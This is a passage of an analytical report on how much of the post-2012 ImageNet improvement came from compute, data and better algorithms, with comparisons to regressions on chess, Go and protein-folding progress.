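The following numbers illustrate the size of the adjustment. They use an elasticity borrowed from elsewhere and are not estimates from contest data.

The winning error improved by 0.42 natural-log units a year faster after 2012 than before. Using Sevilla and colleagues' doubling times of 21.3 and 5.7 months, compute growth rose from 0.39 natural-log units a year in the earlier period to 1.46 in the later one, an increase of 1.07. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated the elasticity at 0.154 from the top-1 accuracy of neural networks on ImageNet. With that elasticity, faster compute growth would explain 1.07 × 0.154 = 0.165 of the slope change, or about two-fifths, and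 0.255 a year would remain as d.

For compute to explain all of the slope change, the elasticity would have to be about 0.39. Each doubling of compute would then cut the error by 24 percent, compared with 10 percent at an elasticity of 0.154. Such a high elasticity also fits poorly with the years before 2012. Compute was already growing by 0.39 a year, which at that elasticity should have improved the error by 0.15 a year, but the error improved by only 0.09 between the 2010 and 2011 winners. The residual trend b would have to be negative, as if methods had been getting worse. This is only weak evidence against growth in inputs as the whole explanation, because the old pace is estimated from two contests.

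By the same calculation in reverse, AlexNet would have needed about 11 times more compute than the trend to produce the 2012 jump's excess improvement of 0.36 at an elasticity of 0.154. It may well have had that much. AlexNet used more than 150 times the compute at the 2011 end of Sevilla and colleagues' old trend, and about 12 times the compute at the 2012 start of their steeper one. But these trends cover milestone systems from every field, so they are weak evidence of how much compute the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 used.

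So compute could account for the jump in this calculation, but that would not make AlexNet just an old method with more resources. The elasticity describes how neural networks improve with compute. It implies that a network with an eleventh of AlexNet's compute would have had an error of about 23.6 percent, as the old trend predicted. That network would still have won the contest, because the actual runner-up had an error of 26.2 percent.

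The elasticity is the weakest part of the example. It comes from AlexNet and later networks, and it may not hold for the support vector machines that won before 2012. It is also not quite an elasticity of the error, because Erdil and Besiroglu model accuracy as the product of two S-shaped functions, one of compute and one of data, and the 0.154 appears in the compute function. In their formula, the elasticity of the error can never exceed 0.154, and their fitted values imply that one percent more compute would have lowered AlexNet's top-1 error by only about 0.07 percent.

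The contest scored top-5 error, which probably responds more strongly to compute than top-1 error does. In the Baidu experiments, its data elasticity was 1.6 times that of top-1 error. If the same ratio applies to compute, the elasticity of 0.07 becomes about 0.11. As a rough check, averaging five AlexNet networks instead of using one multiplied training compute by five and lowered top-5 error from 18.2 to 16.4 percent, an elasticity of about 0.065. Averaging copies is a fairly crude way to use compute, so a larger single network might have gained more.

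| Elasticity of compute | Where it comes from | Share of the slope change explained (percent) | Compute above trend needed for the 2012 jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Top-1 error at AlexNet, from Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted values | 18 | about 180 times |
| 0.11 | The same, scaled up for top-5 error | 28 | about 27 times |
| 0.154 | Erdil and Besiroglu's coefficient | 39 | about 11 times |
| 0.229 | Upper end of their 95 percent interval | 58 | about 5 times |
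| 0.39 | Value needed to explain the whole slope change | 100 | about 2.5 times |

Two-fifths therefore looks like an overestimate of the share of the slope change that compute explains. The estimate would be lower if compute growth were measured only in the contest's own systems. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, compute grew by 1.02 natural-log units a year, which is 0.63 above the old rate, compared with 1.07 above it for the field as a whole. At an elasticity of 0.154, the smaller increase would explain less than a quarter of the slope change.

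### Why the contest cannot supply its own elasticities

The contest has too few records to estimate everything from them, which would otherwise be the better approach. It ran from 2010 to 2017 and produced eight yearly winners, while the equation with inputs has seven coefficients and the longer version, in which elasticities can change, has ten.

The problem is worse than having seven coefficients and eight winners suggests, because only two of the winners came before 2012. Whatever the elasticities α, β and γ are, we can choose a and b to fit those two points exactly, so the early contests carry no information about the elasticities. All three would have to be estimated from the six winners between 2012 and 2017, along with the new level and the new slope. In effect, the regression would estimate how neural networks respond to inputs and apply that estimate to the older systems. It could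 not estimate the response to data even for neural networks. The contest's training set hardly changed, so log N(t) is about zero every year for winners who used only the supplied images.

Compute does vary, but it moves almost in step with the terms for time. Statisticians call this collinearity. Suppose that log compute followed a straight line up to 2012 and a steeper straight line afterwards. Its path would then have the same shape as the break that the regression is looking for, and the data would establish only one relation between the two unknowns:

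0.42 = d + 1.07α

If α is zero, d equals the whole slope change. If α is 0.154, d is 0.255, and if α is 0.39, d is zero. All of these pairs of values fit the records equally well. The worked example uses one pair, chosen using only information from outside the contest.

Real compute figures do not follow a perfect line, and a regression would estimate the effect of compute from the departures. In 2014 the runner-up's VGG16 used about eight times as much compute as the winning GoogLeNet. Comparing those two alone would suggest that more compute makes results worse, but the difference in results reflects the two designs more than the effect of compute. With six winners, one such contrast can determine the sign of α.

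Van Leeuwen and colleagues found such instability in a real dataset. One group in their study had more than 42,000 pupils and over 320,000 scores, but only eight test dates. In the basic model, the pupils' rate of learning fell by 7.3 points when schools closed. Adding a term to let learning slow with age turned that fall into a rise of 24.8, and adding another for the second closure made it a rise of 38.5. The standard errors stayed at 0.5 or below throughout, so they didn't reflect this uncertainty. The large number of pupils didn't help because there were too few test dates. Similarly, ImageNet's many test images make the measurement of each winner's error precise but don't add years to the series.

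Estimating a break in level and slope takes at least two dates on each side, even with no inputs in the equation, and ImageNet has only two before 2012. Van Leeuwen and colleagues collect rules of thumb of six, eight or twelve dates. In their simulations, the chance of detecting a slope change depended mainly on the number of dates.

Yearly winners are not independent either, since each year's entrants start from the previous winner's design, so one unusually good year improves later results. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies*, a guide with an example from ambulance care, says it is usually necessary to adjust for such correlation. But van Leeuwen and colleagues cite simulations in which ordinary regression did better than models with this adjustment when there were fewer than twelve dates. A series this short has too little data to estimate the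 adjustment.

More years of data would not remove a bias that Barro describes for national economies. When input growth and unmeasured technical change rise together, a regression attributes the effects of both to the inputs. Teams that train larger networks also tend to have newer designs, so a freely estimated α would probably be too high and d too low. Errors in measuring compute bias the estimates in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

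### Borrowed elasticities, pooled benchmarks and bounds

Economists usually take the elasticities from another source, subtract the inputs' contribution and examine what remains. With the ImageNet records, this leaves four coefficients to estimate from eight winners. Economists can estimate elasticities from the shares of national income that go to labour and capital, assuming each earns what it adds to output. Benchmark points have no market price, so the elasticity has to come from another regression or an experiment.

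The closest existing regression is by Thompson and colleagues. In a sample of 51 deep learning models tested on ImageNet, they related log error to the log of the computation in one pass through the network, and found an elasticity of 0.11. It stayed at 0.11 when they added a yearly trend to represent better algorithms. This is reassuring because their sample, unlike a list of yearly winners, includes models of different sizes from the same year. But all the models are deep networks, so the regression can't test for a break between older methods and deep learning. It also describes average models rather than the best ones, which set the records. For models near the best result at each level of compute, they found a weaker response, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.09.

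Experiments separate a new method from a rise in inputs even more cleanly, because a laboratory can hold the design fixed and change only the input. But they can take a lot of computing. The Baidu study used roughly 50 years of graphics-processor time to estimate elasticities of data for a handful of designs.

With a borrowed elasticity, any error in the input series carries over into the residual. Barro reports that the standard calculation put Singapore's yearly productivity growth near zero, while Chang-Tai Hsieh, using returns on capital instead of the official investment figures, found 2.2 percent. Hsieh explained the difference by arguing that the national accounts had overstated capital growth. In the ImageNet series, the compute figures for the 2010 and 2011 winners are equally weak.

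A milder form of borrowing is Bayesian estimation, which starts with a range of plausible values for each coefficient, called a prior, and updates it using the data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho recommend it for research fields with few observations in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Erdil and Besiroglu had already needed priors in their ImageNet model, even though their dataset was far larger than a set of eight winners. Without priors, the coefficients on data took unrealistic values in about 5 percent of resampled datasets. They also assumed a constant yearly rate of algorithmic progress because they had too little data to estimate each year separately.

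Their priors centred both the elasticities and the yearly trends on zero, which pulls all of these estimates towards small values, and the pull would be stronger with only eight winners in the data. For research effort, the prior might determine the estimate almost entirely, since Erdil and colleagues report that the data often cannot rule out an effect of zero.

Pooling several benchmarks adds observations instead of assumptions. Each benchmark keeps its own starting level and pace, while all of them share the elasticities. Deep learning also reached different fields in different years, and this helps to separate its effect from whatever else happened in 2012. The cost lies in the word "share". Using the computing capacity of the hardware behind each model, Thompson and colleagues estimated elasticities for five benchmarks:

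| Benchmark | Task | Elasticity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | image classification | 0.07 | 13 |
| MS COCO | object detection | 0.02 | 33 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | question answering | 0.13 | 16 |
| CoNLL 2003 | finding names in text | 0.02 | 13 |
| WMT 2014 | English–French translation | 0.02 | 13 |

The simple average of the elasticities is about 0.05, which is too low for two of the benchmarks and more than double the estimate for the other three. Part of the spread may come from the scoring. Translation systems are scored on overlap with a human translation, and even a good human translator would fall short of the maximum, so much of what the regression counts as error cannot be eliminated. Letting each benchmark have its own elasticity avoids a misleading average but loses most of the benefit of pooling. Few of these benchmarks go back far enough to show a break in 2012. MS COCO, SQuAD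 and this translation test all appeared after that year, so they can only improve the estimate of an elasticity.

The third remedy is to report bounds instead of a single answer. Erdil and Besiroglu's 95 percent interval for their coefficient runs from 0.075 to 0.229. With the field's compute growth, compute therefore explains between 19 and 58 percent of the ImageNet slope change. With the compute growth of the contest's own systems, it explains between 11 and 34 percent. With OpenAI's faster doubling time of 3.4 months and the top of the interval, compute would explain slightly more than the entire change. Bounds that include every published growth rate therefore exclude hardly anything. But the highest figure is easy to discount for this contest, because it assumes faster compute growth than the estimates for the winning systems show.

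Narrower bounds thus depend on defending particular inputs for particular systems, and they cover only the uncertainties the analyst includes, which here concern only compute. The number of competing teams also grew, and any effect of that growth is still part of the remainder.

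## How much of the ImageNet gain after 2012 came from compute and data?

Compute and data account for about 30 to 60 percent of the gain in accuracy over AlexNet, depending on which later network it is compared with. This estimate comes from Erdil and Besiroglu, who credit the rest to better algorithms and are also the source of the 0.154 elasticity in the worked example. Two other studies used different methods and also found large contributions from both compute and algorithms. None of the three studies includes systems from before AlexNet, so they cannot show whether progress was faster after 2012 than before.

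### Effective compute and effective data

Erdil and Besiroglu extended Thompson and colleagues' dataset of 124 vision models tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from each paper. They left out re-implementations, whose reported accuracy they found unreliable, and networks found by automated design searches, which probably respond differently to compute.

With their estimates filled in, the model of top-1 accuracy is

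accuracy = s(K) × s(M)

K = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

M = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × log(images)

Here s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. K is the effective compute budget and M is the effective data budget, both on a log scale. Compute and the number of images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logs are zero for AlexNet. The formula gives AlexNet 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7 percent, close to the 63 percent in the dataset.

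Because accuracy is a product, each factor limits how high it can go. With the methods of 2012 and ImageNet's own training images, unlimited compute would have raised accuracy to at most 85.6 percent. Unlimited images with AlexNet's compute would have raised it to at most 70.9 percent, so compute limited AlexNet more than data did.

The model uses the calendar year as a proxy for algorithms, which none of its variables measure directly. The two yearly coefficients, one for compute and one for data, are therefore residual trends.

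| Coefficient | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Year, in effective compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| Log compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| Year, in effective data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| Log images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

The yearly trend in effective data could well be zero. Better algorithms seem to have improved compute efficiency much more than data efficiency.

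The zero-centred priors are normal distributions with a variance of 1 for the two constants and 0.09 for the four slopes. Erdil and Besiroglu chose the variances that best predicted models left out of the fit. A variance of 0.09 means a standard deviation of 0.3, nearly twice the largest slope estimate, so the priors probably only mildly pull these estimates towards zero.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In this model, a year of progress adds 0.159 to K, as much as multiplying compute by 2.8. Effective compute therefore doubles every 12 × log 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 8.1 months when training compute is held fixed. The published figure is slightly longer, at 8.95 months, because it is an average over many refits of the model to resampled data. Its 95 percent interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, so algorithms might have multiplied effective compute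 by anything from 1.4 to 10 a year.

### Dividing the gain between algorithms and compute

The effect of extra compute in this model depends on how good the algorithms already are, so there is no single correct way to split a gain among the inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each raises the predicted accuracy, and averages these increases over every possible order.

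The step from AlexNet to ResNet-152 makes a small example with two inputs. ResNet-152 came three years later and used about 21 times as much compute on the same training images. The fitted coefficients give four predictions:

| Algorithms of | Compute (multiples of AlexNet's) | Predicted accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 60.7 |
| 2015 | 1 | 68.8 |
| 2012 | 21 | 68.1 |
| 2015 | 21 | 74.4 |

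Better algorithms add 8.1 points if they are added before the compute and 6.3 if they are added after it, so their Shapley value is the average, 7.2 points. Compute adds 7.4 points if it is added first and 5.7 if it is added second, for an average of 6.5. Algorithms account for 52 percent of the total gain and compute for 48 percent.

The published shares are for other pairs of networks. ResNeXt-101 is a later variant of ResNet. BiT-L and ViT-e are large Google networks first trained on image collections other than ImageNet.

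| Comparison | Algorithms (percent) | Compute (percent) | Data (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65 | 35 | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71 | 29 | – |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41 | 47 | 12 |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42 | 44 | 15 |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34 | 41 | 25 |

ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 appeared in the same paper and share the same central idea, but compute accounts for 35 percent of the gain with ResNet-50 and 48 percent with ResNet-152, because ResNet-152 is larger. Claims such as "algorithms explain two-thirds of the progress to 2015" therefore depend heavily on which network is used to represent 2015. The contest's winning entry used ResNet-152, so the more even split is the better guide to how the record improved.

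The shares are also uncertain because the coefficients are. With everything else unchanged, compute's share of the step to ResNet-152 would be 31 percent if the compute coefficient were at the bottom of its interval and 57 percent if it were at the top.

Data contributes nothing to the first two comparisons because those networks used the same images as AlexNet. It contributes more to the later ones than its small coefficient suggests. Under the 2012 formula, moving from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to a collection of 3 billion raises the maximum accuracy the data allows from 86 to 91 percent. The higher limit makes a large difference for a network approaching 90 percent accuracy, though little for one at 61 percent.

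Still, the data coefficient looks low. For a network like AlexNet, the fitted model implies that the data elasticity of top-1 error is only about 0.014, compared with 0.309 in the Baidu experiments. Part of the gap arises because training on more images normally takes more compute, and the regression's compute coefficient includes the effect of that extra compute. The extra images also came from outside collections whose labels don't match ImageNet's categories, so they probably helped less than extra ImageNet images would have.

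The study's dataset gives AlexNet a top-1 error of 36.7 percent, which Krizhevsky and colleagues reported for an average of seven networks, two of them trained on extra images. The compute and data figures in the model are for a single network. This mismatch makes AlexNet look more efficient than it was and the gains after it look smaller, which affects how far the shares apply to the contest.

Second, the study breaks down a much smaller improvement than the one in the contest. Accuracy rose by about 13.8 percentage points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, based on the paper's other comparisons (its table gives 23.7 for this pair, which is inconsistent with them). That is a 38 percent fall in top-1 error in three years, while the contest winners' top-5 error fell by 78 percent. The different scoring rule and the winners' averaging of several networks explain some of the gap, but nobody has estimated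 how much each factor contributed to the larger fall.

### Fixing the accuracy and measuring the compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured algorithmic progress more directly in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the training operations that later networks, mostly from public code, needed to match the 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. By 2019 the required compute had fallen 44-fold, which they describe as a halving every 16 months. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 4 passes through the training images, compared with 90 for AlexNet, and used about half as many operations per image.

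The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy did not fall with every new design. GoogLeNet, the basis of the winning entry in 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. VGG-11, a smaller relative of that year's runner-up, needed 38 percent more, although it ended up more accurate. A design can therefore be more accurate than an earlier one but use compute less efficiently, at least at low levels of accuracy.

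The 44-fold figure depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the later networks lowered their learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which often made those networks look two to four times more efficient. But nobody had tuned them to reach a modest accuracy quickly, so with tuning they may need even less compute.

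The two researchers also estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs in any field by a 25-fold gain in the efficiency of reaching AlexNet's accuracy. They called this estimate speculative, and it has little bearing on ImageNet, whose record holders used far less compute than the largest runs. ResNet-152 used 21 times AlexNet's compute. Multiplying that by three years of algorithmic progress gives between 100 and 340 times AlexNet's effective compute, depending on whether algorithms halved the compute needed every 16 months or every 9.

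### Regressing error on compute

Thompson and colleagues' regression results changed as they collected more data. In the 2020 version, compute per pass through the network explained 43 percent of the variation in ImageNet performance, and a yearly trend explained another 12 percent. In a 2022 revision, they counted all the operations used to train 80 models, including any training on outside images. Compute alone then explained 71 percent of the variation, with an elasticity of 0.082, which means that halving the error takes roughly 5,000 times as much compute.

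Adding a yearly trend to the revised regression lowered the elasticity to 0.065, whereas adding one to the first version had left it at 0.11. The trend therefore accounts for about a fifth of the apparent effect of compute in the revised data, as one would expect when newer networks are both larger and better designed.

The revised coefficients imply that the error fell by about 5 percent a year with compute held fixed, and that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 11 months, which is between the other two estimates. This only partly confirms the nine-month figure, because Erdil and Besiroglu built on the same collection of models.

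Because this regression is linear in logs, one can divide a gain without Shapley values. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, three years of the trend lower log error by 0.15, and the 21-fold increase in compute lowers it by 0.20. Compute's share is therefore 57 percent, compared with 48 percent in the logistic model. Both studies find that both inputs mattered, but the shares differ enough that quoting either too precisely would be misleading.

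### The choice of accuracy threshold

The measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time of the required compute at five levels of top-1 accuracy. The last column below applies their coefficients to a network trained on AlexNet's data.

| Top-1 accuracy (percent) | Halving time (months) | Compute needed with 2012 methods (multiples of AlexNet's) |
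|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.72 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 7.46 | 53 |
| 80 | 6.71 | about 97,000 |
| 84 | 5.35 | about 450 million |
| 88 | 0.67 | no amount is enough |

The required compute rises steeply as the target approaches the 85.6 percent ceiling. Better methods that raise this ceiling even slightly save an enormous amount of compute for targets near it, so the halving time becomes very short. At a high enough target, algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the gain, because the old network could not have reached that target with any amount of compute. The multiples in the lower rows extrapolate far beyond any system in the data, and only their pattern is informative.

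Most of the more than tenfold range comes from the last row. Between 60 and 80 percent accuracy, the halving time changes by only a month. Hernandez and Brown found similar stability, with efficiency doubling every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at ResNet-50's.

This stability undermines Erdil and Besiroglu's suggestion that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because they chose a low threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu's own model gives a halving time of less than eight months at an even lower threshold. They also suggest that re-implementations missed gains from faster software libraries, but both studies count operations, which a faster library doesn't usually reduce. The simplest explanation for the disagreement is imprecision, since Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months.

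### Newer estimates

The nine-month figure for vision is still in use. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used four sources to set the rate of efficiency progress in a model of automated AI research. The only source on computer vision was Erdil and Besiroglu's, which suggests that no newer vision estimate has replaced it.

Recent work has concentrated on language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied a similar approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 22,000-fold gain in all. Using experiments and extrapolations, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for a 3,360-fold gain, most of it from changes that help more at larger scale. A first-pass calculation in *Note on Selection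 Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) suggests that observational studies like the first overstate the yearly rate of progress about ninefold. These results don't measure progress on ImageNet, but they give reason to think the nine-month figure may be optimistic.

With enough data, researchers can also test whether the elasticity of compute changed, but the ImageNet contest is too short for this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports a regression with a separate compute coefficient for each period. The coefficients for later periods were all higher than the baseline of late 2022 to 2023, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A similar test using data from before and after 2012 would provide direct evidence about the complements account.

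### Why these estimates do not test for a break in 2012

All three ImageNet studies start with AlexNet, so D(t) in the break equation equals 1 for every model in their data. The level shift c then becomes part of the constant, and the slope change d becomes part of the yearly trend. A regression on these models can estimate b + d, the residual trend after 2012, but it cannot separate d from the earlier trend b.

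AlexNet's own advance is missing for the same reason. Hernandez and Brown believed older systems would have needed much more compute to match AlexNet, but they didn't try to calculate how much. They argued that the first system to reach a new capability might represent a gain of 100-fold or more, and that their 44-fold figure may therefore greatly understate progress in image classification over the period.

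Another limitation is that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant yearly rate because they lacked data, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant. Progress could have been faster than their average just after 2012 and slower later, or the reverse. There is some reason to doubt a constant rate, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains in language models to two large changes rather than to a steady series of small ones.

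The large residual trend is good evidence against one version of the resource account, that researchers after 2012 simply gave AlexNet's design more compute. The fitted model implies that 2012 methods would have needed about 5,000 times AlexNet's compute to match ResNet-50, whereas the larger ResNet-152 used only 21 times AlexNet's compute. The exact multiple is an extrapolation, but plausible errors in counting compute could not close so wide a gap. Hernandez and Brown credit the later gains mainly to techniques for deep networks, such as batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers.

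The residual trend is large, but it isn't obviously faster than progress before the field adopted deep learning. At AlexNet's level of compute and data, the fitted trend lowers top-1 error by about 7 percent a year. The contest's winning top-5 error had already fallen by 9 percent between 2010 and 2011. The two figures use different error measures, and the earlier one includes the effect of any growth in inputs, so subtracting one from the other would not give d.

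Fields without neural networks have also had rapid algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown cite a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems, in which software searches for the best combination of choices under constraints. On fixed hardware, the software doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years. The head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark, so it may overstate the progress. Even so, efficiency that doubles every 9 to 16 months is not by itself a sign of deep learning.

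The residual may also include things other than better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens such estimates to growth accounting, where the same caution applies. In language models, the residual includes better training data and possibly more favourable ways of testing, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models*. For ImageNet, it could include cleaner outside data, in addition to the unmeasured trial runs and research effort.

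## What do records spanning 2012 show once inputs are counted?

Chess and Go records begin decades before 2012, and researchers have estimated the computing power behind many of the programs. These records cover progress before deep learning, whereas the ImageNet studies start with AlexNet. Two studies fitted models to long records like these. Neither included a term for a break in the trend, so any evidence of one has to come from how far the later systems lie from the fitted line.

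### Regressions for chess, Go and protein folding

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on performance and computing power in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a straight line relating performance to the base-10 logarithm of computing power. Their chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019. Their Go analysis starts in 1990, because little is known about the hardware of earlier programs.

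Chess and Go players are rated in Elo points, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 percent against them. In protein folding, the task is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of components. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the prediction matches the structure found in the laboratory.

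| Field | Measure of computing power | Systems | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained (percent) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | positions examined per second | 31 | 242 Elo | 88 | 180 Elo |
| Go | operations per second | 104 | 246 Elo | 49 | 396 Elo |
| Protein folding | total operations | 5 | 6.7 points | 87 | 5.8 points |

It makes sense for chess ratings to rise in a straight line. Each further move that a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must examine, so exponential growth in computing power produces a steady increase in depth. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses this argument to explain why the best programs' ratings rose in a "strikingly linear" way, from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011. That is about 37 points a year, almost the same as the average of 37.6 that Thompson,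 Ge and Manso found for the whole period to 2019.

The percentages in the table measure how closely the systems fit the line, although the paper presents them as the share of improvement that computing explains. The two can differ a lot, as they do in Go. Computing power there grew by 95 percent a year, which at 246 Elo points per tenfold increase comes to about 71 points a year. The programs gained about 84 points a year on average, though that figure includes the years before 1990. By this estimate, computing accounts for more than four-fifths of the progress in Go, even though it explains only 49 percent of the variation among programs.

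Two series that both rise over time will fit each other well whether or not one causes the other. To guard against this, Thompson, Ge and Manso repeated the analysis using changes from one observation to the next. The gain from ten times as much computing stayed fairly high in Go, at 209 Elo points, but fell to 93 in chess, where computing now explained only 3 percent of the variation. In weather forecasting, computing explained 73 to 94 percent of the variation in the original regressions. In the repeated analysis, it explained 37 percent for three-day forecasts and at most 8 percent for forecasts further ahead.

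According to the paper, this test is demanding because designers may need time to make use of new hardware. The chess result also looks unreliable. It uses 82 observations, while the original regression used 31, and its typical error is about 1,770 Elo points, roughly the entire improvement in chess programs from the 1960s to 2011. Still, the weather results suggest that much of the close fit comes from the shared upward trend.

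### Why computing gets the credit for better software

Suppose that chess strength depends on computing power C and on software that improves by μ points a year:

Elo = a + β log₁₀ C + μt

If log₁₀ C rises by a constant g each year, a regression of Elo on log₁₀ C alone estimates a slope of β + μ/g instead of β. In chess, g is 0.14, so computing power takes about seven years to grow tenfold, and the 242 points include any gains from better software over those seven years. A high percentage of explained variation doesn't rule out this bias, because steady software improvement also keeps the systems on a straight line.

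The chess measure mixes the two causes even more directly. Faster code raises the number of positions examined per second on the same machine, and the regression counts this as more computing power.

Thompson, Ge and Manso defend a causal reading of the regression by citing experiments in these fields and the hundreds of millions of dollars that organisations spent on larger computers. This is good evidence that more computing improves results, but it doesn't show that the improvement is as large as the regression's slope.

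Experiments that hold hardware or software fixed give a better idea of how much each contributed. Adamczewski (2022) compared chess engines at a fixed processor clock speed and, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, found that hardware had been roughly twice as important as software in the history of computer chess. If that ratio applies to the regression, about 160 of the 242 points came from computing and 80 from seven years of better software. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had planned on a gain of 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, which also allows for some contribution from software.

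Other estimates are similar. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, relays a comparison by the chess programmer Bob Hyatt, whose engine Crafty gained 360 Elo points on the same hardware over 15 years. Hyatt attributed about one-third of the improvement to software and two-thirds to hardware. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, which puts Adamczewski's ratio at the bottom of that range. Hernandez and Brown explain that, for chess and Go, Grace took the gain from doubling hardware from earlier literature and credited all remaining improvement to software. Grace suggested treating the results as optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract more attention.

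Software seems to have mattered more in recent chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares version 3 of *Stockfish*, a leading open-source engine, with version 13, released eight years later. Giving version 3 eight times the computing power closed only 30 to 50 percent of the rating gap. The range probably reflects two measurements of the gap, 631 points in Stockfish's own tests and 379 on a list that compares many engines. Version 3 needed 32 times the computing power to match version 13, but at the long-run rate of 38 percent a year, computing power would have grown only about 13-fold in those eight years.

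The ratio can change because software and hardware don't contribute independently. Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Newer engines are designed to play at a much higher level than older ones. An experiment that measures how much computing an old engine needs to reach modern strength therefore counts this adaptation as a software gain. At a lower level of play, the new engine might show a smaller advantage.

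Protein folding offers the clearest comparison between a regression and an experiment. Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers, gave one fixed prediction method more computing power by letting it generate more candidate structures for each protein. Thompson, Ge and Manso report the results in an appendix, where the text and the table disagree. For the hardest proteins, the text gives a gain of 3 percent from ten times the computing power, while the table gives 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 points out of 100. The regression across different systems gives 6.7 points. The text's figure, if it means 3 points, is less than half of that, and the table's figure is less than a twentieth.

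Most of the regression's slope for protein folding therefore seems to come from changes in method that arrived together with more computing. Some of the difference may also exist because other methods gain more from extra computing than Rosetta's search does. A regression that fits a single slope to all systems cannot separate these two explanations.

### AlphaGo and AlphaFold against the fitted lines

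If deep learning were just another way to use computing power, its systems should lie close to the trend lines for other systems. Go is the better test because its data include many programs from before deep learning.

Thompson, Ge and Manso give AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, a rating of 5135. Their fitted line implies that this rating would take about 10^14.8 billion operations a second, some 30 million times the speed of a supercomputer at the oil company Eni that they describe as the world's most powerful in commercial use. Even if AlphaGo Zero had played its games on that whole supercomputer, the line would predict a rating of only about 3290. That is more than 1,800 points too low, over four times the typical miss.

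Inflated ratings explain only part of the gap. The best human player was rated about 3800, so AlphaGo Zero's rating must rest largely on games against other programs, which can exaggerate differences. The gap measured in Stockfish's own tests was 1.7 times the gap on the independent list. If AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best human were inflated by the same factor, its true rating would be about 4600, still 1,300 points above the line.

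AlphaGo Zero's distance from the regression line is good evidence of a break in Go progress relative to playing hardware. But the regression counts only the computing power used to play, and systems like AlphaGo used most of their computing in training. The AlphaGo training runs were among the largest of their time. The distance therefore reflects both a better method and the training compute that the regression leaves out. This omission matters far less for older programs, which mostly searched and did little or no training.

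Thompson, Ge and Manso also fitted the line to all the programs together, rather than forecasting from earlier systems. The strongest recent programs therefore probably pulled it upwards and made the gap look smaller. Monte Carlo tree search, another new method in the period, evaluates moves by playing out many simulated games. It greatly improved Go programs from 2006 without deep networks, so any estimate of the old trend depends on whether it includes those years.

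AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, used about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. The line predicts a score of 89 for that much computing, and AlphaFold 2 scored 92, a difference well within the line's typical error. However, the line rests on only five systems, and AlphaFold 2 used the most computing of the five, so it largely determines the slope it is supposed to test. The computing figure for the first AlphaFold is a guess, set at four times that of a published imitation, and the authors warn that it may leave out much of the system's training.

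Using the Rosetta@home experiment as the baseline instead suggests that more computing explains only part of AlphaFold 2's higher score. The five systems span a 100,000-fold range of computing power, and the regression line puts the one with the least at a score of about 55. If each tenfold increase in computing added 0.3 to 3 points, the older method would reach 57 to 70 with as much computing as AlphaFold 2, which scored 22 to 35 points higher. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a small experiment over five orders of magnitude, but it does show that AlphaFold 2's place on the regression line is not evidence that computing alone produced its score.

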